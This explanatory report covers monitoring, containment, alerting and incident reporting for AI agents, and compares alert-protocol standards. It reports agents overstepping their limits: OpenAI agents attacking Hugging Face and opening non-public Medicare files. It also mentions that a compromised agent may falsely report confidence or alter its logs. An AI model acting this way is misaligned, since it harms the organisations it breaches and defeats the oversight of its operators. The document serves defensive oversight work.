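| Incidents repaired | 122 of the 122 that were repairable | 134 (94%) | 43 (91%) |
| False alarms on safe tasks | Not reported | 0 of 50 | 0 of 35 |

Many of the risky tasks led to no incident because the agent refused or failed to complete them. The code agent's incidents included 28 installations of untrusted software, the risk closest to the maintenance agent's work. AIR detected and repaired all 28.

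The code agent's perfect repair rate applies to only about a fifth of its incidents. The researchers treated the rest, such as deleting a sensitive file or posting one online, as irreversible, so AIR could only try to prevent them from happening again.

The researchers also wrote the rules from the tests' descriptions of each risk, so the results show how AIR handles incidents that someone had foreseen. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, detection was 85% for the code agent, 96% for the simulated-home agent and 89% for the browser agent. Some of GPT-5's remedies were impossible, such as restoring a deleted file.

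No false alarms in 85 safe tasks is encouraging, but the true rate could still be as high as about 3.5%. At 10,000 runs a day, that would be 350 abandoned tasks daily. A false alarm might also create a new rule that keeps blocking legitimate work.

AIR took 17 to 38 seconds on average to confirm and repair an incident, depending on the agent. It also made safe tasks take about 40% longer for the two agents where the researchers measured this. They suggest running the checks in parallel on a smaller, faster model.

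AIR is probably better suited to handling mistakes than attacks, because the agent judges and repairs its own actions. Xiao and colleagues recommend passing cases to a person or a separate check when the agent reports low confidence. But if a fraudster has taken control of the invoice agent, it may report high confidence that nothing is wrong. The bank and the login service therefore need to be able to act without relying on the agent.

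### False and forged alerts

The false alert on Tuesday delayed three payments by less than an hour. It would have been more serious if the vendor had switched all its customers to the new backup server that morning. If 200 companies' monitors had raised the same alert, and each company's agent paid ten invoices an hour, banks could have held as many as 2,000 payments an hour.

A burst of identical alerts about one vendor suggests a common cause, which could be a planned update or an attack on the vendor. A bank could reasonably keep the holds in place while it asks the vendor about the cause, and wait for the answer before revoking any credentials.

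An attacker might also send false alerts, perhaps to stop a competitor's payments. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* illustrates the risk of accepting unverified claims with the Border Gateway Protocol, which directs traffic between the networks that form the internet. Any network can claim, without proof, to have a route to another. In 2008, a Pakistani internet provider trying to block YouTube within the country accidentally sent out routing information that made the site unavailable worldwide. The paper notes that networks have been slow to adopt a verifiable version of the protocol, which suggests that an alert protocol should include verification from the start.

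A signature shows who sent an alert but not whether the alert is true. An attacker who controls the company's monitoring service can send false alerts with valid signatures. The bank can limit the damage by letting each sender request holds only for its own agents, and by phoning any sender that suddenly requests many holds.

A forged withdrawal of an alert could do more harm than a forged alert, because it might release a payment to a thief. The bank should therefore demand at least as much evidence to lift a hold as to impose one. AWS follows the same principle by requiring several people to authorise an agent's return.

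### Responses that trigger one another

One automatic response can cause behaviour that triggers another. Suppose the bank rejects the invoice agent's payments instead of holding them, and the agent retries each one every few seconds. The bank's detector flags the retries and alerts the company. The company's monitor treats the bank's alert as independent confirmation of its own first alert, which was caused by a new backup server, and raises the severity. The company's login service then revokes the access of every invoice agent the company runs.

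If each alert sets off *r* further alerts on average, one false alert leads to an expected total of

1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*)

alerts, as long as *r* is less than 1. The total is 2 when *r* is 0.5 and 10 when *r* is 0.9. When *r* is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit.

Operators can reduce *r* in several ways. If every related alert includes the same case number, the company's monitor can identify the bank's alert as a response to the company's own warning and avoid counting it as new evidence. Circuit breakers can stop dependent workflows from retrying endlessly. Operators can also require a person to review a case after one or two automatic steps.

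### Work left half done

Containment may interrupt an agent partway through a task. For example, a company might cut off its invoice agent after the bank has accepted a payment but before the agent has recorded it in the accounts. When the agent resumes, the invoice would appear unpaid, and the agent might pay it again. Giving each invoice a permanent payment reference would prevent this if the bank refused to process the same reference twice. The list of pending operations that AWS recommends saving would also show staff what to check.

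The maintenance agent is easier to interrupt than the invoice agent because it works on its own copy of the code, which its owner can discard. It therefore makes sense to stop the maintenance agent at any point, but to let the invoice agent finish recording an accepted payment first if the danger allows.

Some completed actions can also be reversed. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes "rollbacks", which would void or undo what an agent has done, much as banks void fraudulent transactions. Some effects cannot be undone, such as physical harm caused by an agent that operates a robot. Easy reversal could also make developers and users less careful, because someone else would bear the losses from their mistakes. The paper suggests offering rollbacks through insurance, so that users pay a premium or part of each loss.

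Rollbacks cannot replace early containment. Wang, Pei and colleagues found that later repairs could correct a run's result but did not make the run itself safer.

### Two warnings between organisations in 2026

The company and the bank could respond quickly because they had agreed in advance how to exchange alerts. In two incidents involving OpenAI's agents, warnings reached other organisations without such an agreement.

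In the first case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data.

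On 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert about unusual activity, which OpenAI then had no reason to connect with Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's investigators found evidence of a link and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found among its agents' files. When the companies compared evidence, they found the same account in both investigations.

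OpenAI might have been able to act earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs before the attack. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The account of what OpenAI knew after 13 July, and when, therefore comes largely from OpenAI.

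Stopping the agents also took several steps. On 20 July, OpenAI halted the evaluation in which they had been running. On 23 July, it reported that it had shut down all work using that family of models. It then found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July.

In the second incident, the agents' operator noticed first, but took weeks to warn the victim. An OpenAI agent opened non-public files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal on 18 June, or 19 June in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the later events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The times between them, counted by calendar date, were:

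| Stage | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI discovers and documents the incident | 18 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 55 |
| OpenAI notifies Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 |
| The agency confirms the vulnerability and takes the portal offline | 10 to 15 September | 5 |

OpenAI sent its warning to an email address where the public can report security problems. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that this inbox attracted hoaxes and that staff checked it once a day. They saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. The agency rated the incident low-impact, and the prime minister's office learned of it on 19 September, nine days after the email.

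A better channel could have cut some of those last days, but most of the delay came before OpenAI sent anything. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts".

At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not emailed the agency.

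A later incident suggests that faster detection makes a large difference. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unintended internet use. Kwon said this had allowed the company to warn the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. However, OpenAI had also promised by then to notify victims before it fully understood what had happened, so monitoring may not be the only reason for the quick warning.

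Early warnings are also more likely to be wrong or trivial. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. If every developer sends partial information to public inboxes, real warnings may become harder to find among hoaxes. An early notice would be easier to use if the sender addressed it to a known contact and stated what was not yet confirmed.

### Incident reports by and about agents

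Alerts are for immediate action, while incident reports help people understand what happened and prevent it from happening again. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes a reporting system with three parts: tools for people and agents to collect evidence and file reports, filters that remove worthless reports, and ways to analyse and respond to large numbers of reports.

Existing systems collect reports only from people. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* argues that agents could be useful witnesses because they will take part in many interactions that no developer sees. If the invoice agent emails a supplier's agent a hidden instruction, the invoice agent's vendor may never learn what the instruction did at the other end, but the supplier's agent could report it. Such reports would be especially valuable for agents that people run on their own computers, since no company monitors those.

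Agents could also produce many convincing false reports, which an attacker might use to distract a regulator from a real incident. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that linking each report to a verified person or organisation could reduce this risk. But the agent described in a report may still be anonymous, which would leave investigators little to follow up.

Companies may hesitate to report incidents that damage their reputation. The paper cites aviation, where confidential reporting lets the industry learn from its mistakes. It adds, however, that holding companies accountable will probably require some government intervention.

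### What a report on a compromised agent should contain

Investigators need far more detail than the bank needed to hold a payment. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, draw on 23 experts to propose what a report should record after an attack on an agent. The proposal often asks for the same fact twice, once as the designers intended it and once as it was during the incident. Applied to Tuesday's case, if it had been an attack, the main elements would look like this:

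| Element | What the report should record | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Course of events | Messages, the model's written reasoning, data read and changed, and the source of that data | What the agent received just before it began to read the 400 files |
| Autonomy | What the design allowed and what the agent did without approval | It could pay up to 20,000 alone, and submitted three payments |
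| Tools | The tools available, each actual call with its result, and effects on the operating system | It had no tool for installing packages, yet its machine installed one |
| Identity and delegation | The identity behind each action, and the chain back to whoever started the task | Bank client 5520, with a task that came from the vendor's engineers |
| Other agents | The planned and actual connections, and the messages exchanged | None planned; the report should say whether any took part |

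Even though Tuesday's alarm was false, the delegation record would be useful because it would show that the vendor's engineers had told the agent to copy the files. The agent's profile allows only accounts-payable staff to set its tasks, so the company might want to change the profile or the contract.

Gathering this evidence creates risks. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may alter its logs, and that someone might attack a company just to force it to file a report containing trade secrets. They distinguish the evidence a company should keep from the part it should disclose. For example, their list of evidence includes the authentication tokens the agent used, but a report containing working tokens would give readers access to the same systems.

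Pustozerova and colleagues suggest protecting privacy by replacing free text with standard categories, each broad enough to cover many incidents. A rare combination of narrow categories could identify the company, but categories that are too broad may hide what was different about the incident.

The list is preliminary, and Pustozerova and colleagues do not test whether investigators can reconstruct an incident from it. It also concerns attacks on agents, whereas the two OpenAI cases involved agents that exceeded their limits without an outside attacker. The researchers think their way of describing an agent could also work for such cases.

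### Duties to report

The law requires only some of this reporting. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act obliges providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, but the duty applies only when there is harm. If a fraudster took control of an agent and the bank stopped every payment in time, the takeover alone would not trigger the duty.

The Act also requires certain logs to be kept for at least six months, but it does not specify fields for tool calls or delegation. An attacker who gradually planted instructions in an agent's memory could remain unnoticed until the earliest logs had been deleted.

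Australia is considering a broader duty. *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government intends to create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review that followed the Medicare incident. According to *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026), officials would consider deadlines for reporting misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents involving agents, but the recommendations set no rule or start date.

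## Judging whether one alert protocol can cover different agents

The bank could act on the invoice alert because it had already agreed with the company on identifiers, fields and responses. It can't negotiate a separate agreement for every agent that sends it payments, so a common protocol would help. But people disagree about how much the protocol should specify.

A full standard would set the format of an alert, the responses to it and the criteria for calling behaviour anomalous. A narrower standard would set only the format and the responses, and let each operator use its own criteria. Some people think agents differ too much and change too fast for any standard to be useful yet.

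### What practitioners have asked for

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as NIST AI 800-4, draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops that NIST held in April and May 2025. About 200 outside experts attended the workshops, along with staff from more than ten federal agencies. The report sorts the problems identified in the workshops and papers into gaps, barriers and open questions.

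One attendee asked for "cross-provider standardization" through an abstraction layer, which is software that hides the differences between providers behind one set of names. Another attendee explained that this is hard to build because teams calculate their metrics differently for each use case, which gets in the way of "easy platform capabilities for monitoring".

The owner of an invoice agent may count payments per hour, while the owner of a maintenance agent counts files changed per ticket. One alert format could include both numbers, but someone would still have to tell the platform which values were worrying.

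Attendees also complained that nobody knew what the plan was once a monitor had detected an anomaly. An agreed list of responses might fix this, but shared detection criteria would not. They were also unsure where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

These remarks show which problems practitioners face, but not how many people share each view. Rao and colleagues took the quotations from notes and did not hold a vote. The workshops also covered AI systems in general, so some comments may not have been about agents.

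In January 2026, NIST issued a public request for information about AI agents. Its questions included how to detect incidents after deployment, how to monitor the places where agents act, and how mature these methods are. NIST also noted that not every threat applies to every agent and asked how to assess a particular agent. It did not ask whether alerts should have a common format, so the responses are only indirect evidence of what people think about that.

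*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) counts more than 80 substantive responses. The most common recommendation was to add profiles for agents to NIST's existing security frameworks instead of building a separate regime. Amazon, Microsoft and the trade body USTelecom took this position. Several respondents, including the non-profit Partnership on AI and the software company Splunk, said standards for logging and observing agents were underdeveloped.

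In May, NIST published its own summary of the responses as NIST AI 800-5, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026). It reports wide agreement that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. Respondents also wanted the government to offer guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards. These views are compatible with either a full standard or a narrow one.

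NIST began its AI Agent Standards Initiative before the responses were due, so some standards for agents seem likely. The more practical question is what they should cover.

### The case for a full standard

The response closest to this position comes from the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from advanced AI. Mallah (2026), in *NIST RFI Response*, argues that anomaly detection for higher-risk agents should flag five things:

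- actions outside a predefined scope
- attempts at unauthorised access
- unusual communication between agents
- an unexpectedly high rate of starting new agents
- use of computing resources well above the baseline

Mallah also argues that the monitor should be able to shut an agent down, because an agent may do a lot of damage while a person is still reading the alert. This strengthens the case for shared criteria. If the bank's program is to hold payments without human approval, it helps for every sender to use the same definition of "anomalous".

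Shared criteria would also make it harder for a vendor to raise its own alert threshold so that its agent looks well behaved. Mallah wants people without a commercial interest in an agent to identify its risks, and these criteria would give them a standard to check the agent against.

Another argument, which Mallah also makes, concerns failures that spread between agents or affect thousands of them at once. Noticing such a pattern requires combining findings from many companies. If one company reports an anomaly after 50 files and another after 5,000, the total number of alerts means very little.

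A full standard need not treat all agents alike, which addresses the usual objection that they differ too much. Mallah proposes describing each agent by its autonomy, authority, potential impact and operating environment, and using this description to decide how closely to assess it. Alerts could work the same way, with stricter criteria for an agent that can move money than for one that only reads documents.

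However, Mallah's five items turn out to depend heavily on the agent:

| What to flag | Invoice agent | Maintenance agent | What the monitor has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action outside scope | Changing a supplier's bank details | Changing the live product | The agent's profile |
| Unauthorised access | A request that the accounting system refuses | A request that the code-hosting service refuses | Only that the service refused |
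| Unusual communication | Any message to another agent | A message to anything except its test helpers | The profile, and perhaps the history |
| Too many new agents | One | Many more test helpers than a run usually needs | The profile and the history |
| High resource use | Reading 400 files in an hour | Reading far more than similar replacements required | The history, and the size of the task |

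Only refused requests look much the same for both agents, and even a single refusal may come from either an attack or an expired password. The list gives monitors useful shared names for events, but most of the criteria still come from each agent's profile and history. As with MI9's tiers, sorting agents into groups would help only if the agents in each group behaved alike.

Some problems do not yet have criteria to standardise. For example, Mallah acknowledges that no validated method exists for predicting or detecting coordination that emerges among many agents.

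The transfer experiments also count against a full standard for now. A detector's ranking of runs sometimes carried over to new agents, but its false-alarm rate often did not. But these experiments mostly tested detectors fitted to one set of agents, so they don't rule out a set of criteria designed from the start for many kinds of agent.

### The case for sharing only the message and the responses

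Part of the OpenID Foundation's community group on AI and identity wrote the foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The response accepts that trust varies with context and policy, but argues that "the infrastructure used to convey trust can be standardized". It recommends a common way to send security events between systems, and names the foundation's own Shared Signals Framework as one possibility.

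The bank and the code-hosting service could then receive alerts through the same channel and check their signatures the same way. Each would still decide how to respond, and the company would decide what counts as unexpected for its two agents. The Foundation publishes the standards it recommends, so it has an interest in this outcome, but the argument doesn't depend on choosing those standards.

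*Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026), from the think tank CNAS, argues that two agents built on the same model can present radically different risks, which is a reason to set alert criteria separately for each agent. The paper lists ten factors that affect an agent's risk, including who can send it input, what it may do, whether its actions are reversible and how well it is isolated from sensitive systems. It concludes that no single configuration suits every deployment.

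Hayum and colleagues do want shared standards for verifying agents' identities. They also suggest it may be possible to attach an "agent intention statement" to each deployment, so that others can check its behaviour against its stated goals. If the invoice agent's statement gave its goal as paying supplier invoices of up to 20,000, the bank could recognise a payment of 30,000 as unexpected without seeing the rest of the profile. But the company or its vendor would write the statement, and the bank would have to trust that it was accurate and current.

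The OpenID Foundation cites DOCSIS, the standard for cable modems, as a precedent for large shared trust systems. Manufacturers give each modem a certificate, the modem checks that new software has a valid signature before running it, and operators can revoke keys across their networks. The system covers hundreds of millions of modems from many manufacturers, which shows that competing companies can share a way to identify devices and withdraw trust from them.

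However, people can agree more easily about a modem's signature than about an agent's behaviour. Anyone who checks the signature with the same key gets the same answer, but two sensible people can read the invoice agent's trace and disagree about whether the agent needed 400 files.

The main objection is that a bank may receive a correctly formatted alert and not know how seriously to take it. It would help if the alert included figures for the possible loss, the time left and the sender's past accuracy. But a dishonest or careless sender could exaggerate its accuracy, so the bank should keep its own record of how many of each sender's alerts proved justified. The bank can then judge a sender's criteria by their results, without seeing the criteria. This works poorly for a sender that is new or sends only one alert a year.

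A shared message also has to name the right agent, which is often impossible at present. The OpenID Foundation reports that people in many industries let agents log in with human credentials. Its members have seen agents at private equity firms use partners' accounts to read email and documents, and agents at insurers decide claims while logged in as adjusters. If the invoice agent used a clerk's login, an alert could identify only the clerk's account. The bank might then block the clerk, who would be the best person to fix the problem.

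Even agents with their own logins can be hard to describe. The Foundation says existing identity frameworks can't represent the instructions that make two agents on the same model behave differently. There is also no agreement on whether an agent keeps its identity after an update, so the bank's count of past alerts could either restart from zero after each update or continue.

The vocabulary for events also needs work. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing US government definitions of a security incident don't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. The usual definitions involve someone gaining access they should not have, so an alert protocol needs a different event type for an agent that deletes a live database with its own valid credentials.

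### The case for waiting

Even supporters of standards worry about whether they can keep up. In papers that Rao and colleagues reviewed, Manheim and colleagues argue that standards written today are unlikely to be sufficient in a year, because their target keeps changing, and Naihin and colleagues note that both agents and their environments can change. The OpenID Foundation says that slow, methodical standards work struggles to keep pace with AI companies' releases.

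An alert protocol limited to today's event types could fail without anyone noticing. A program might label a new kind of misbehaviour "other", and the receiver might have a rule to ignore "other". A rule that still looks for one of OpenTelemetry's old attribute names can fail just as silently.

Trade associations tend to stress the harm a bad standard could do. CCIA (2026), which represents computer and communications companies, warns that overly prescriptive or blanket regulation could hold back useful agents without improving security much. Wallsten and Oh Lam list CCIA among nine associations that asked for voluntary guidance. ACT, another of the nine, cautioned that guidance written with the largest companies in mind could shut out small developers.

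These associations are probably closer to this position than any other respondent, but they asked for voluntary guidance rather than for no standard. A voluntary message format would be compatible with most of what they said.

Wallsten and Oh Lam add that a standard can be hard to abandon. If NIST chose one company's design for agent identity, every other company would have to build for it. Courts might use the standard to judge whether a company had been careful enough, and government buyers and insurers might require it. The standard could become compulsory in practice even if NIST called it voluntary. Wallsten and Oh Lam don't think one company could dictate the rules at present, because the responses came from firms in many parts of the market.

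The argument from speed is strongest for criteria and event types, and much weaker for the rest of the message. Whichever model the invoice agent uses next year, the company will still need to sign its alerts and include the time of the event and the bank's client number. A protocol can also allow new fields, as Shared Signals does.

Mallah agrees that guidelines will be out of date by the time they take effect, but draws the opposite conclusion. He wants NIST to write them for the agents it expects and to treat advanced agents as untrusted until someone has verified them. He thinks informal standards could be nearly as useful as formal ones because time is short.

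Delaying a standard also causes problems. OpenAI had to send its Medicare warning to a public inbox because there was no agreed channel. Until there is a standard, companies that need something better will make private arrangements, which a later standard would have to replace.

### The precedent of the Intrusion Detection Message Exchange Format

Computer security faced a similar problem around 2000, when every intrusion detector described attacks in its own way. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, set out to write a common format. It produced *The Intrusion Detection Message Exchange Format* (Debar, Curry and Feinstein, 2007), usually called IDMEF or RFC 4765.

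An IDMEF message is either an alert, which reports a suspicious event, or a heartbeat, which shows the receiver that a detector is still running. Alerts use XML, a text format for structured data. They have fields for the detector, the time, the source and target of the attack, and a name for what happened. They can also include an assessment of severity, confidence and any action already taken, and senders can put anything else in a field for additional data.

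IDMEF did not define when a detector should raise an alert. Senders chose their own names for attacks, although they could add a reference to a public list of known vulnerabilities. Senders also calculated confidence in their own ways, and Debar and colleagues caution that receivers often should not compare confidence values from different detectors.

The working group closed before the IETF had approved IDMEF as a standard, and the IETF published it as experimental. Prelude, an open-source system for collecting security alerts, adopted IDMEF as its own format, and the open-source detector Snort could send alerts to Prelude. But many commercial products kept their own formats or sent lines of text to a log server, and IDMEF did not become the common format for intrusion detection alerts.

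Several things probably held IDMEF back. By 2007 companies had already connected their products in other ways. A vendor that adopted IDMEF had to change its software, while much of the benefit went to customers who wanted to combine that vendor's product with a competitor's. Its XML messages were also bulkier than lines of text. Even a receiver that could read every field still had to be configured to recognise each detector's names for attacks.

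IDMEF resembles the proposal to share only the message, so its history is a warning to supporters of that proposal. Its designers showed that a common format was possible, but too few companies had a reason to use it. Shared criteria would not obviously have helped, because they would have given vendors even more to change. IDMEF also arrived after companies had settled on other formats, which is a slight argument against waiting.

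An alert protocol for agents might have a better chance of adoption, because the alerts often go to another organisation that can insist on it. A bank could refuse large payments from any agent whose operator can't send alerts. Liability could also encourage adoption. Mallah argues that organisations will adopt security practices once they know that failures expose them to legal liability, and that government purchasing rules could set a minimum.

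Names for events would need more attention than they received in IDMEF. CAEP's `risk_reason` field has the same weakness today.

### A test that could decide the matter

Most of this disagreement is about facts that nobody has measured. Researchers could send alerts about many different agents to receivers with no prior information about those agents, then check what the receivers can do with the alerts.

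The agents should differ in purpose, model, framework and origin. Two options for each would give 16 combinations, such as a vendor's invoice agent that uses the first model and the first framework. For vendors' agents, the monitor should receive only the records that a customer would normally get.

The test should also include a seventeenth agent whose purpose the protocol's writers did not know in advance, such as scheduling medical appointments. Otherwise, they could write a protocol that works well for invoices and software maintenance but not for other tasks.

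Each agent would complete legitimate tasks, including unusual ones such as an audit or a year-end check of balances. The testers would plant an incident in some runs. They know which runs those are, so people would need to label only two groups of the remaining runs: those that a detector flags and a random sample of those it doesn't. Two people should label each of these runs independently, using the agent's profile and task.

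False alarms are rare, so estimating their rate precisely takes many runs. If a detector wrongly flags 3 of 300 acceptable runs, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. If it wrongly flags 30 of 3,000, the range narrows to 0.7% to 1.4%. Giving each of the 16 combinations 3,000 acceptable runs would require 48,000 runs, about 50% more than in *OpenClawBench*.

Testers could halve this by choosing eight combinations in which every pair of features, such as the invoice purpose and the first model, appears twice. The results would show roughly how much each feature matters, but less reliably how the features interact.

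The testers would then send alerts in three versions:

| Version | Message | Criteria for an anomaly |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | A CAEP event with a reason in the sender's own words | Each agent's own |
| Full message | Fixed event types, evidence, possible loss, time left, past accuracy and a requested response | Each agent's own |
| Full standard | The same as the full message | The same for every agent |

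Comparing the minimal version with the full message shows what a richer common format adds. The full standard differs from the full message only in adding common criteria, so comparing those two shows the effect of the criteria.

#### Which fields senders can fill

For each field, the testers would count how often the sender supplies a correct value. They should report the rate for the worst agent as well as the average. If senders can supply evidence in 95% of alerts about in-house agents but only 35% of alerts about vendors' agents, the 65% average would not show that the field usually fails for vendors' agents. Testers should count a wrong value as a failure but record it separately from a blank, because a wrong session number could make a bank hold the wrong payments.

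#### Whether receivers choose the same response

The testers would show each alert to several receivers of the same kind, such as five banks, and ask each to choose from a fixed list of responses. Some agreement happens by chance. Suppose the banks hold payments after 50% of alerts, log 30% and ask a person about 20%. Two banks that chose at random in these proportions would agree 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of the time. If they actually agree 80% of the time, Cohen's kappa is

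(0.80 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) ≈ 0.68.

Besides measuring whether the banks agree, the testers should compare each response with the one experts choose after reading the whole trace, because five banks that ignored every alert would agree perfectly. A bank that holds a payment when the experts would only have logged the alert has made a costly mistake, even if the other four banks did the same.

#### How precision varies

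Testers decide how many incidents to plant, so they should measure the detection rate and false-alarm rate for each agent, then calculate precision at a realistic base rate of incidents.

In the earlier example, the maintenance agents' alerts had a precision of about 65%. If common criteria raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 9% and left the detection rate unchanged, precision would fall to about 17%. The same criteria might work well for the invoice agent, so the testers should compare the two versions separately for each agent.

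#### Repeating the test after updates

The argument for waiting to standardise is that models and frameworks keep changing, so a single round of tests can't assess it. After six months of normal updates, the testers should repeat all the tests with the same protocol and the same software for filling in alerts. If senders could fill in a field in 98% of alerts in the first round but only 60% in the second, that would suggest it was too early to standardise that field.

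#### Results that would favour each answer

The testers should choose their pass marks before they see any results. The figures here are only suggestions:

| Measure | Favours a full standard | Favours sharing the message and responses | Favours waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields | Senders fill at least 95% correctly for every agent, including evidence | Senders reach 95% for the agent, time, event type and request, but not always for evidence | Senders often get even the agent or event type wrong |
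| Responses | Common criteria clearly improve agreement with other receivers and with the experts | The full message reaches a kappa of at least 0.6, and common criteria add little | The full message does no better than the minimal one |
| Precision | Common criteria do about as well as each agent's own, even for the seventeenth agent | Common criteria do clearly worse for some agents | Precision is poor or erratic even with each agent's own criteria |
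| After six months | Fields and criteria both still work | Fields still work, but some criteria need changing | Many fields no longer work |

Based on the evidence so far, the results would probably favour using the same message and responses for different agents. Details such as the sender, the time and the requested response don't depend on the agent's purpose, whereas thresholds have often failed when researchers moved them to other agents. The prediction is much less certain for responses, because *OpenClawBench* found that even people who had the whole trace sometimes disagreed about whether a run was anomalous, and a bank would have far less information.

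The results could also differ between types of event. Shared criteria might work for an agent that searches for passwords but fail for one that reads too many files. The testers should therefore report each event type separately, so that a standard could include shared criteria for password searches and let each operator set its own for excessive file reading.
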